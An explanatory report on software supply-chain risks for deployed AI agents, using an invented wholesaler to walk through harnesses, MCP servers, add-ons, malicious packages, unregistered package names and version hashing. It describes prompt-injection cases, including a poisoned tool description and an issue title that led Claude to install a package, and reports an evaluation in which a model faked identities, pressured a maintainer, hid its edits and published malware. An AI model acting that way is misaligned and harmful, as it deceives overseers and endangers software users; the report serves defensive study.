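# Software supply chain risks in deployed AI agents: tracking agent versions and detecting unexpected code execution

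## What a deployed AI agent is made of

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Given a request that a chatbot would answer with text, an agent may edit files, query a database or send an email. The model runs inside a harness, the program that builds the model's input, calls the tools and runs the commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic likewise calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

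Few organisations write all of this themselves. Most rent the model from one company, install a harness from the same company or another, and take tools, code libraries and instructions from many more suppliers, some of them individuals working in their spare time. These suppliers, and the routes by which their work arrives, make up the agent's software supply chain. A fault or malicious change at one supplier can reach every agent that uses its work. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), a risk list from a community security project, lists supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution separately. The two often occur together, because a component from a careless or hostile supplier can cause code to run that nobody asked for.

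### Terms and history from ordinary software

Most of the vocabulary predates AI agents. A package is a bundle of reusable code with a name and a version number. Developers publish packages to a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and an installer downloads them from there. A dependency is a package that other software needs in order to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so one installation can bring in hundreds of packages that nobody explicitly chose. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether two copies are the same.

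A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Some of the most serious vulnerabilities allow remote code execution, in which an outsider makes a machine run code of the outsider's choosing. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US signals intelligence agency, describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-49596, in MCP-Inspector, a program for testing agent tools during development. Before version 0.14.1 fixed the problem, the program accepted unverified input, so an attacker could run code by sending it crafted messages. A firm that knows which version it has can quickly check whether it is affected, but one that doesn't know whether anyone ever installed MCP-Inspector has to search for it first.

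Large organisations learned from two incidents how much work that search takes. In 2020 attackers slipped malicious code into updates of Orion, SolarWinds's network-monitoring product. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and those customers then had to work out which versions they had run and on which machines. In December 2021 a remote code execution flaw became public in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write log messages. Many of the firms at risk had never chosen to use Log4j, because it had come in as a dependency of a dependency, often inside other companies' products. Security teams spent weeks hunting for copies. Both incidents strengthened the case for the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

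### An invented firm

The example from here on is Brackwater, an invented plumbing-parts wholesaler with 600 staff and three agents. Forty developers and analysts have a coding agent on their laptops. A customer-support agent in the cloud answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. An invoice agent reads a shared mailbox, matches incoming invoices to purchase orders and queues the payments.

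### One request through the coding agent

A Brackwater developer asks the agent to fix a failing delivery-date test. This request starts a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The details vary between harnesses, but all eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied run some version of it.

The harness first assembles the model's input, and the developer's request is a small part of it. In Codex, the input includes base instructions for the particular model, which OpenAI ships inside the harness and a settings file on the laptop can replace. It also includes definitions of the available tools. Some tools belong to the harness, such as the shell tool that starts commands, and some to the model provider, such as web search. The user adds others, usually through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent). After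 these come a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions from the settings file, text from instruction files in the project's folders, the name of the working folder, and finally the request. Codex can also insert notes from earlier sessions. Barbaste and colleagues report that a background agent extracts and consolidates these notes without human review.

The base instructions and built-in tools stay fixed until the harness updates, but the rest of this material can change while the agent is running. Someone editing the project can change an instruction file, and an MCP server can announce a new list of tools mid-conversation. OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority of anything in the model's input and never reaches the laptop. Brackwater could therefore record every file on the laptop and still lack part of that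 input.

Next, the model proposes a command. The harness sends the input over the network to the provider's servers, which return either a final message to the developer or a request for a tool call. In this case, it is a call to the shell tool to run the failing test. The command has not yet run on the laptop. *SkVM* (2026) explains that the agent has no direct contact with the outside world, and that the harness registers the tools and dispatches the calls. The model is the only component at work in this step. The provider fixed the model at release, but Brackwater has to trust the provider about which version answered.

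The harness then decides whether to run the command. In the July 2026 release that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Codex checks the command against written rules that allow it, forbid it or require approval. A second model session can review commands that would need the user's approval. Codex also has a sandbox, which is operating-system restrictions on which files and network addresses a process can access. The rules and the sandbox code come with the harness, but Brackwater can add its own rules.

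Running the test also uses code from neither OpenAI nor Brackwater: the programming language's interpreter, the test runner, and every package the project depends on. These are already on the laptop. But if the test fails because a date library is missing, the model may propose installing one. The harness then runs the installer, which downloads a package that was not on any Brackwater machine that morning from a public registry. The package may include a script that runs during installation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists this among the risks of third-party components: tools and agents that load new packages as they run increase exposure to untrusted code.

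Last, the harness appends the command's output to the input and queries the model again, repeating this loop until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message. Bolin notes that one turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. Each result adds new text to the model's input, and an unknown third party may have written that text, as with an error message from a package, a README file or a web page. An attack that places instructions to the model in such text is called prompt injection. Tool results are therefore also part of the agent's supply chain, and they arrive while the agent is running.

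Parts of an agent that are fixed until the harness updates can still change often, because harnesses update often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two established developer tools, Visual Studio Code and GitHub's command-line program. One illustration in the paper shows an update that took effect without any action by the user. The researchers also ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The paper adds that users who notice such changes tend to blame the model.

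### MCP servers, add-ons and instruction files

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common message format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect models with tools and data. In the terms of MCP's documentation, the coding agent is a host, which opens one client for each server. The server may be a local process or a remote service. The security company Wiz's *Research Briefing* compares installing a local server to installing any other package, since both involve running someone else's code on your own machine. A remote server runs on a third party's host, according to Red Hat, so Brackwater has no file to inspect or hash for its records. The NSA adds that an approved server can often change its capabilities or data access without asking for approval again, and that users often never learn of the change.

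An add-on is a skill or plugin that someone installs into an agent. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. A plugin can bundle skills with MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. Nine of the eleven harnesses in the Barbaste study support skills, and eight support MCP. Claude Code users find plugins through marketplaces, which Anthropic describes as catalogues created and shared by someone else. According to Anthropic, a settings file in a shared project can enable a plugin for everyone who works there, but it does not download the plugin to their machines.

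An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is plain text that an agent reads as guidance. A line telling the agent to run a setup script before every test can lead to code execution just as a program can, but a scanner that compares package names with a list of known flaws will miss it. Harness makers disagree about how much to trust these files, and Barbaste and colleagues describe three open-source examples. Hermes scans each file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file on a match. Pi loads instruction files even from folders that the user has not marked as trusted. OpenCode will also fetch them from a remote URL.

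### Whose permissions a component has

On an ordinary laptop, the operating system grants permissions based on the user account running the code, regardless of who wrote it. A coding agent runs under the account of the developer who starts it. The processes it starts normally inherit that account's permissions, as does every package running inside them. Even a date library, which has no need for the developer's saved passwords, can read them if the developer can. Pi's built-in tools run with the user's permissions and no further check because, according to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* reports a warning in Claude Code's documentation that plugins can run arbitrary code with the user's privileges.

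Sandboxes narrow this inheritance where they exist. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's harness, have built-in sandboxes for three operating systems, and Claude Code offers one as an option. Barbaste and colleagues list four of the eleven harnesses as having none. A sandbox may also cover less than its owner assumes. The one in Codex applies only to the harness's own shell tool, and Bolin says that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and must enforce their own guardrails.

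On remote services, credentials determine what an agent can do, as the user account does on a laptop. An agent reaches an email or payment service by presenting a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password, and any component that holds the token can do whatever it permits. Tokens often grant broad access. According to the NSA, users of the GitHub MCP server grant blanket access, and the tools may then read and write across both private and public code repositories.

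Firms give agents broad access because it saves trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's access and approves payments, while the logs show only normal activity by a trusted agent. The scenario would apply almost unchanged to Brackwater's invoice agent.

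### The support agent and the invoice agent

Brackwater's developers built the other two agents themselves. For the support agent they used a framework, a code library for building agents. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) analyses the source code of 5,399 programs of this kind and sorts their parts into agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory and control policies (rules such as human approval before a sensitive action). In its worked example, one agent searches the web and may hand over to a second, which sends email through a remote MCP server. The two share a memory, and every email needs approval. The framework connects the email tool to the second agent using a list of tools, and the model's output during the run determines whether the tool is used. Because no line of the program calls the tool the way ordinary code calls a function, software that traces function calls can miss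 the dependency.

The invoice agent contains a coding harness, even though its only job is to pay suppliers. Its developers used Anthropic's kit for building agents, which, according to Anthropic, bundles the Claude Code program and runs the same loop. A flaw in Claude Code may therefore also affect the invoice agent.

Both agents also keep memory between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that a malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory in one session and influence an unrelated session weeks later. If an agent reads email from anyone, any sender can supply content to its memory.

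The table lists Brackwater's components. The harness release rate is the one Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured; the other entries are illustrative.

| Component | Agents | Supplier | How often it changes | Fixed at release or fetched while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All three | Model provider | Every few months | Fixed by the provider, on the provider's servers |
| Laptop harness | Coding | Harness vendor | 1.5 to 18 releases a week | Fixed until an update, which may be automatic |
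| Framework or agent kit | Support, invoice | Framework vendor or Anthropic | When Brackwater's developers upgrade | Fixed at release |
| Packages | All three | Companies and volunteers, through registries | Any day | Mostly fixed in the cloud; often fetched on laptops |
| Local MCP server for the stock database | Coding | Independent developer | At any restart, if the start command asks for the newest copy | Either |
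| Remote MCP servers for email and tickets | Support, invoice | Outside services | At any time, without notice | Outside Brackwater's control |
| Add-ons | Coding | Marketplace authors | When the author publishes and the laptop updates | Either |
| Instruction files | Coding | Brackwater's developers; authors of any project they download | With any edit | Read afresh in new sessions |
| Settings and permissions | All three | IT department and individual staff | At any time | Editable after release |
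| Memory | All three | The agents, from whatever they read | Most sessions | Accumulates while running |

Brackwater has contracts for the model, the laptop harness and the remote services. The packages, the local MCP server and the add-ons are free, and a developer can install any of them without telling the IT department, so the firm's purchasing records don't list much of the code that runs with its staff's permissions.

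## What counts as a supply-chain compromise of an agent

If the free MCP server on a Brackwater laptop starts sending copies of the stock database to a stranger, the theft could have several causes, and the repair depends on which one it is. The server's author may have written it to do that, or someone may have stolen the account an honest author uses to publish updates. The stranger may have found and used an accidental bug in the server. Or the developer's agent may have installed the wrong program because a setup guide gave an unregistered package name, which the stranger then registered.

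An attacker compromises an agent through its supply chain when the attacker controls a component that the agent runs or loads. By this definition, an accidental bug in a component makes the agent vulnerable but does not by itself compromise it. Security teams still usually treat such bugs as supply-chain risks, because the firm inherits them from a supplier and often has to wait for that supplier to fix them.

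OWASP's risk list takes the wider view in its entry ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. The only reason Sotiropoulos and colleagues give for the entry in their announcement of the list is that experience with MCP and A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, had revealed "how easily runtime components could be poisoned". The emphasis on runtime is new, since older supply-chain advice mostly assumes that a firm assembles and checks its software before releasing it.

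### Bugs, fakes, takeovers and unowned names

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, had a serious accidental flaw in January 2026, CVE-2026-25253. Its control page accepted a server address from a web link, connected to that address without asking, and sent along the user's stored access token. If a user clicked a hostile link, the attacker got the token and could use it to run commands through the victim's installation. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in a release dated January 30. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, says that this was not a supply-chain attack, because the fault lay in OpenClaw's own control interface. That is right about the attack, but a firm that had installed OpenClaw still received the flaw from a supplier.

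Other components are malicious from the start. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* describes at least seven packages, several of them published in late June 2026, whose names imitated Anthropic, OpenAI, LangChain and other suppliers of developer tools. Their install scripts collected data about the user's code-hosting, remote-login and cloud identities, and the packages were downloaded about 20,000 times. They were traced to a cybersecurity startup. Whatever the startup's intent, a firm that installed one of these packages has no clean version to go back to.

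Attackers have long given malicious packages names that resemble those of genuine ones. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) argues that agents make this problem worse because they look up packages automatically, without a person checking the name. It also describes a variant that needs no misspelling, in which an agent's tool registry picks a malicious tool called "report" over the genuine "report_finance".

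A fake package can also enter an agent as a dependency. The software-security company ReversingLabs describes an npm package that was presented as a tool for encoding data and validating hashes but sent out any secrets it found on the machine. In February 2026 a code change added it as a dependency of openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous crypto-trading agent. The agent then ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to users' wallets. ReversingLabs attributes the package to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group, and says the group's packages have been better at fooling coding agents than at fooling people.

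The best-known malicious MCP server is harder to classify. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' programs. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp, which Postmark had not published, was copying its users' mail. The first fifteen versions had worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every message. The same developer had published the package under Postmark's name from the beginning, so nobody had taken it over. But a reviewer of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, so for anyone relying on reviews, the case looks much like a takeover.

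In an actual takeover, an honest publisher loses control. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that on August 4, 2026, someone seized the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of JavaScript storage packages, and published malicious releases of every package in the family. Installing any of these releases ran a script that downloaded a program for stealing credentials. The attacker's code also added five files to every branch of every project it could reach, including settings that make Claude Code and Visual Studio Code run the malicious program when somebody opens the project. A firm that went back to July's version of keyv would have removed the malicious package but not the settings files.

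An unowned name is a package or web domain name that a document mentions or a model invents, but that nobody has registered. No component exists until someone registers the name, and the first person to do so decides what everyone who follows the reference will get. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, lists ordinary reasons for such references: a project changed its name, an abandoned name lapsed, someone mistyped a line, or an AI model drafting the page made up something plausible. A developer who tries to install a missing package gets an error and looks for the right one, but that error disappears once somebody registers the name.

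| What went wrong | Would an older version help? | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw | Only if the flaw is recent | Install the supplier's fix |
| Malicious from the start | Rarely; postmark-mcp is an exception | Remove the component and replace every password and token it could read |
| Taken over later | Usually | Return to the last good release, replace passwords and tokens, and look for anything the bad release left behind |
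| Name nobody owned | No, because none exists | Correct the document, remove whatever the agent installed, and replace passwords and tokens |

### The boundary with prompt injection

Prompt injection can do the same damage as a supply-chain compromise without changing any of the agent's components. Suppose a customer sends Brackwater's support agent a message with a hidden instruction to refund ten orders, and the agent obeys. The attacker has used the channel that Brackwater provides for customers, and every component is still the one that Brackwater chose. The message belongs to the agent's supply chain only in the loose sense that it comes from outside, and a definition of compromise that included it would make every hostile email a supply-chain attack. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put hidden prompts in a separate category, ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack.

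A practical test for a supply-chain compromise is whether Brackwater would have to replace part of the agent afterwards. A package that someone has taken over is still there for the next task, whereas deleting the refund message leaves the agent as it was.

A poisoned tool description is both a prompt injection and a supply-chain compromise. A hostile MCP server can offer a harmless-looking calculator whose description, which the harness passes to the model, says the model must first read the user's saved passwords and include them in the call. The attack works by prompt injection, since plain text steers the model and no program code has to change. It is also a supply-chain compromise because of how it reaches the model. The description comes with the server and returns in every session until Brackwater disconnects the server or the author rewrites the description.

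If the same sentence appears in a support ticket that a legitimate server fetches, it is ordinary injection. A similar distinction applies to files in a downloaded project. An instruction in AGENTS.md counts as part of a component because the harness loads that file in every session, while the same words in a README reach the model only if the agent opens it. Content can also become part of a component through the agent's memory. The email that misleads Brackwater's invoice agent is content, but the false note the agent then saves is a corrupted component that somebody has to find and remove. OWASP puts corrupted memory in a separate category, ASI06.

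The "GitHub MCP exploit", which OWASP's announcement cites as an example of ASI04, looks misplaced by this test. According to the security company Invariant Labs, which described the exploit in May 2025, an attacker posted an issue (a bug report) containing instructions in a public code repository. An agent that read the issue through GitHub's genuine MCP server followed the instructions and copied data from the user's private repositories into public view. Nobody had tampered with the server, so reinstalling it would not have helped.

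The same attack can also be a supply-chain compromise for some victims and not for others. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reconstructs a February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding harness whose developers had Claude sort incoming issues automatically. The sorting program pasted each issue's title into Claude's prompt, and someone opened an issue whose title told Claude to install a certain package first. The attack led to a malicious release of Cline, version 2.3.0, which was on npm for about eight hours before the maintainers marked it as unsafe. Cline's developers suffered a prompt injection through ordinary content, while anyone who installed version 2.3.0 in those eight hours suffered a supply-chain compromise, because an attacker had taken over a good component.

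### The llms.txt study

The most direct evidence that agents install packages under names no one owns comes from an August 2026 study of llms.txt files. An llms.txt file is a page that a website publishes for AI models to read. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, describes it as a small, curated map that saves a model from reading through the site's HTML. The files on software product sites often include installation steps.

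Alon Hertz, a researcher at the security group Pandex, collected these files from defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, he and his colleagues found 8,265 files on 6,214 live domains. On 120 of those domains, or about 2 per cent, one file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Heaton adds that these 120 files contained 227 install commands, which developers paste into a terminal without much thought.

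The researchers then registered some of the free names and published harmless packages under them. Each package sent a message back to the researchers when somebody installed it. The first message came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also logged which process had started the installation, and the logs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, a harness from Nous Research.

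Other accounts of the study give slightly different numbers, but the differences don't change its findings. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* and a Japanese report by 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, both give 8,565 files, 237 references and a first callback after four minutes. The Japanese report adds that Hertz started from about 15,000 companies and that a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. The 237 references include web domains as well as packages, which may explain part of the difference in numbers.

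三村 also describes a follow-up test with five model configurations and two command-line agents, in which the task gave only a vendor's name. In some runs the agent looked for the vendor's documentation by itself, found the install command and installed the unregistered package.

At least one attacker outside Clerk, a company that provides login services, had already registered an npm package under the name of a command in Clerk's documentation for agents. The documentation didn't make clear which package contained the command. People usually run such commands with npx, a program that comes with npm and downloads a package of that name from the registry if it doesn't find one locally. The attacker's package sent information about the user's machine to an outside address. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to name the genuine package.

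The callbacks prove that code chosen by an outsider ran on machines the outsider had never accessed. The attack did not require a stolen password, a software flaw or a hostile instruction to a model. If the process logs are right, coding agents started the installations, which a download count alone could not establish.

They are weaker evidence about the victims. Hertz calls the companies "Fortune 500" but has not named them, so outsiders cannot check this. A callback also does not show whether it came from a developer's laptop full of passwords or a throwaway test machine with nothing on it. Some systems install unfamiliar packages on purpose. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes another package, this one malicious, that was on PyPI for about an hour and reached 15 systems, one of which was a security company's scanner that routinely installs and analyses new packages.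 The process logs make scanners an unlikely explanation for most of Hertz's callbacks, though a security company could well use a coding agent to examine packages.

A callback also can't show where the agent got the name. The agent may have found the same outdated command on the vendor's ordinary web pages, or a developer may have pasted it in. Common Crawl cites a study by Semrush, a marketing-software company, that monitored one site's server logs for two months and found no visits from four of the main AI crawlers. This suggests caution about blaming the llms.txt format itself, but it doesn't contradict Hertz, because crawlers gather text in bulk while a coding agent looks for instructions during a task. A developer may also have approved any of these installations. Heaton quotes Hertz as saying that agents don't question vendors' documents and "neither do the humans supervising them".

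Finally, the study doesn't give a rate, because the few dozen callbacks came from an unknown number of agents that read an unknown number of these files. Brackwater can conclude that its coding agent might install a stranger's package based only on a supplier's website, but it can't estimate how often this would happen.

### How many add-ons are malicious

The largest figures on takeovers come from AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 article about a way around pinning, summarizes an earlier study by the company. It says that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR says that in another experiment it published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

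These figures come from AIR, which sells a remedy for the problem they describe. AIR's summary gives no counting method, and an "affected" agent could be one that had downloaded a skill once, had it installed, or ran the altered version. AIR presents the study as its own demonstration, so 134,000 is better read as a measure of reach than as a number of victims.

An attacker can sometimes take over a repository without stealing a password. When a maintainer renames or deletes a GitHub account, the old username can become free, and someone else may be able to register it and recreate the repository at the old address. If AIR worked this way, many of its 925 skills had something in common with Hertz's packages, because marketplace listings pointed to addresses whose owners had given up their usernames.

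Bhardwaj summarises two academic studies from early 2026 that scanned whole registries of agent skills. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* covered 98,380 skills on several platforms and confirmed 157 (0.16 per cent) as malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* covered 42,447 skills and found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. Bhardwaj writes that the first result corroborates the second, but it is hard to see how, because a vulnerable skill need not be malicious. An honest author may, for example, write a skill that carelessly passes a user's text to the command line. The scanner behind the 26.1 per cent figure has a precision of 86.7 per cent, meaning that about 13 in every 100 of its warnings are wrong. If that held across the whole collection, the share of vulnerable skills would be nearer 23 per cent, before adding any flaws that the scanner missed.

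The best registry-wide figure for deliberately malicious add-ons is 0.16 per cent. This is a minimum because it includes only those the researchers could confirm, and malicious add-ons are hard to recognise. In the MalTool experiment, which Bhardwaj cites, researchers had a coding model write thousands of malicious tools. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once, missed most of them.

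The problem is also uneven, which an average across registries doesn't show. Around the start of February 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc filled OpenClaw's marketplace with skills that installed a password-stealing program. Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on offer, or 12 per cent, were malicious. ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of them. The other six made up 0.2 per cent of the marketplace, close to the figure from the big scan. By mid-February Koi's count had risen to 824, in a marketplace that had grown past 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT got 1,184 by counting packages in the marketplace's historical record. A developer at Brackwater who browsed that marketplace during the campaign faced a risk many times the average.

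### An agent as the attacker

A person or a group was behind each of these attacks, but in July 2026 the attacker was an agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people by submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

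AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, covers 122 runs of the exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In the worst sequence, the agent researched the maintainers of a public open-source project, invented several identities and used them to argue for its own code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close.

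The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

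In October, AISI's researchers rebuilt the situation in simulation to examine whether the model had thought the people were part of the game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but that its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

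AISI's agent attempted a supply-chain compromise of everyone who installs the project's software. If the maintainer had accepted the change, those users would have received a good component with malicious code in it. The effect on them would have been the same if a person had written the code. The agent itself was not compromised, because no supplier or outsider had tampered with it. One could still call its model a component with an accidental flaw, since AISI's supplier did not intend this behaviour, but OWASP's separate category for misaligned and self-directed agents, ASI10, fits better. A firm can usually remove a flawed package by installing a fixed version or a rival's product, but the findings about other providers' models make it doubtful that this would work here.

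Mythos 5 had more success in another test, where it published the malicious PyPI package that reached 15 systems. According to Sophos, the model found a document in the test environment with instructions for developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It created an email address, registered an account on the real PyPI and uploaded malware under the missing package's name. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein, reports that the package sent the model credentials from the security company with the scanner, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems. Across this and related incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The 15 systems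 fetched the package during their normal operation, and the model had neither selected them nor known about them.

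## What an agent version is and how it is pinned

Suppose two developers at Brackwater use Claude Code, and one of their agents deletes a folder it should have left alone. The IT department wants to know whether the other agent could do the same, so it asks both developers which version they are running. They report the same release number, which shows only that both laptops have the same program from Anthropic.

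Anthropic's release notes for October and November 2026 describe several ways in which two copies of one release can differ. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which turn parts of the program on or off, from a server. A setting introduced on November 6 stops the fetching, leaving every flag at its built-in value. Organisations on business plans can keep settings on Anthropic's servers, and since October 31 those settings apply without an approval prompt. On November 9, Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model, and saved choices of Fable 5.1 moved to the general name "fable". The move happened immediately on individual plans but only after the organisation allowed it on business plans, so two laptops with the same release of Claude Code could have used different models that day.

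A new release number may mean very little. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine releases of OpenAI's command-line harness between October 27 and November 18, from 0.165.0 to 0.170.0. Two came with no description of the changes.

### A hash of hashes

An agent version is the set of components and settings with which an organisation releases an agent. To compare two versions, Brackwater can write a list with one line per component, giving the component's name and a hash of its contents. It sorts the list so that the order is always the same, and then hashes the whole list. In symbols, if H is the hash function and component *i* has the hash hᵢ = H(contents of *i*), the version is

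V = H(name₁, h₁, name₂, h₂, …, nameₙ, hₙ).

A real hash function such as SHA-256 returns 64 characters and takes too long to work through on paper, so this example uses a toy function that a reader can check with a calculator. Each component of the support agent has a hash between 0 and 996. The toy function combines these hashes by starting with a total of 0 and going down the list of components. For each component, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the component's hash, divides the result by 997, and keeps the remainder as the new total.

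A developer edits the line of the agent's prompt that tells it to ask a person before refunding more than £50. The edit raises the limit to £500 and changes the prompt's hash from 342 to 118.

| Component | Monday: hash | Monday: running total | Tuesday: hash | Tuesday: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the model requested | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Framework | 507 | 162 | 507 | 162 |
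| List of packages | 889 | 926 | 889 | 926 |
| Prompt | 342 | 135 | 118 | 908 |
| Tool list from the email server | 761 | 958 | 761 | 993 |
| Settings and permissions | 95 | **880** | 95 | **968** |

Monday's agent is version 880 and Tuesday's is version 968. Brackwater can tell from the final number only that something changed, so it also needs to keep the list, where the change appears on the fourth line. An attacker could easily write a different prompt that brought the total back to 880. SHA-256, by contrast, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

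Under this definition, Brackwater decides what goes on the list. If the list includes usernames and folder paths, all forty laptops will have different versions, and the comparison will be useless. The list should also leave out passwords, since anyone who sees the hash of a short password can find the password by hashing guesses. Recording the account's name and permissions is enough.

Settings files, which are easy to overlook, belong on the list. If Brackwater had hashed only its packages, reverting to July's keyv after the August attack would have restored July's version number even though the attacker's settings were still in place.

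The framework's hash covers its files, but the model's hash covers only the model's name, because Brackwater never has the model's files. Two agents with the same version therefore contain the same framework code and request a model under the same name, but the models themselves may differ.

### Version and state

Agent state is what changes after release: memory, loaded tools, granted permissions and edited settings. The same setting can appear in both the version and the state. The £500 refund limit is part of the version because Brackwater released the agent with it. If a manager raises the limit to £800 on the running agent, the new value is part of its state, and the difference between the two values is drift. Brackwater can detect drift by recomputing the same list from the running agent and comparing it line by line with the list from the release.

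Memory needs different treatment because it has no correct released value. It is usually empty at release and changes in most sessions, so a changed hash is normal. Brackwater can save dated copies of the memory to see what an agent had stored at a given time.

How much has to match depends on the purpose. Brackwater needs only the versions to find every agent that contains a flawed package, but it also needs the invoice agent's state from last Thursday to find out why that agent paid the wrong account that day. Two agents with the same versions and state may still respond differently to the same request, because models usually generate text partly at random.

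### Four hard cases

The operator cannot access some parts of an agent. The supplier of such a part may be able to attest to what is running, which means making a formal statement that the operator can verify through a signature or enforce under a contract. Without this attestation, the operator can only monitor how the agent behaves.

| Case | What Brackwater can hash | What only the supplier can attest | What Brackwater can only observe |
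|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updates a hosted model and keeps its name | The requested name and the settings sent with it | Which model answered, and with what system message | Changes in its results on fixed test tasks |
| A remote MCP server rewrites its tool descriptions | The server's address and the descriptions it sends | Which code runs behind the descriptions | What the tools return |
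| An add-on updates itself | Its files before and after the update | That its author published the update | What the new code does when it runs |
| Two agents of one version have different memories | Each memory, on a given date | Nothing, unless the supplier hosts the memory | Different responses to the same request |

Observing a hosted model's behavior reveals only large changes. Suppose Brackwater gives its support agent the same 100 test tasks every week, and it usually passes about 90. Chance alone typically makes two such scores differ by about 4 points, so a drop to 86 could easily be chance, but a drop to 70 almost certainly means that something changed. Brackwater would also have to keep the rest of the agent the same across these tests. Otherwise it could blame the model for a change in the harness, a mistake that Ben Sghaier and colleagues warn about. Brackwater doesn't need these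 tests to detect changes in a model that it downloads and runs on its own machines, because it can hash the model's files like any others.

A remote server sends its tool descriptions as plain text, so Brackwater can hash them each time the agent connects. If the hash differs from the approved one, the harness could block the server until someone has read the new text. That would catch a description with a hidden instruction, but it would also interrupt work whenever the supplier corrected a spelling mistake. Bhardwaj describes a tool called MCPShield that keeps hashes of MCP server configurations in a file to reveal tampering. MCPShield does not analyse behaviour, and MCP itself cannot stop a server that claims to search files from also running commands.

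A remote server could also start copying mail to an outsider, as postmark-mcp did, without changing any tool description, so the hash would stay the same. Brackwater wouldn't see the extra copies in its own network traffic either, because the supplier's machine would send them.

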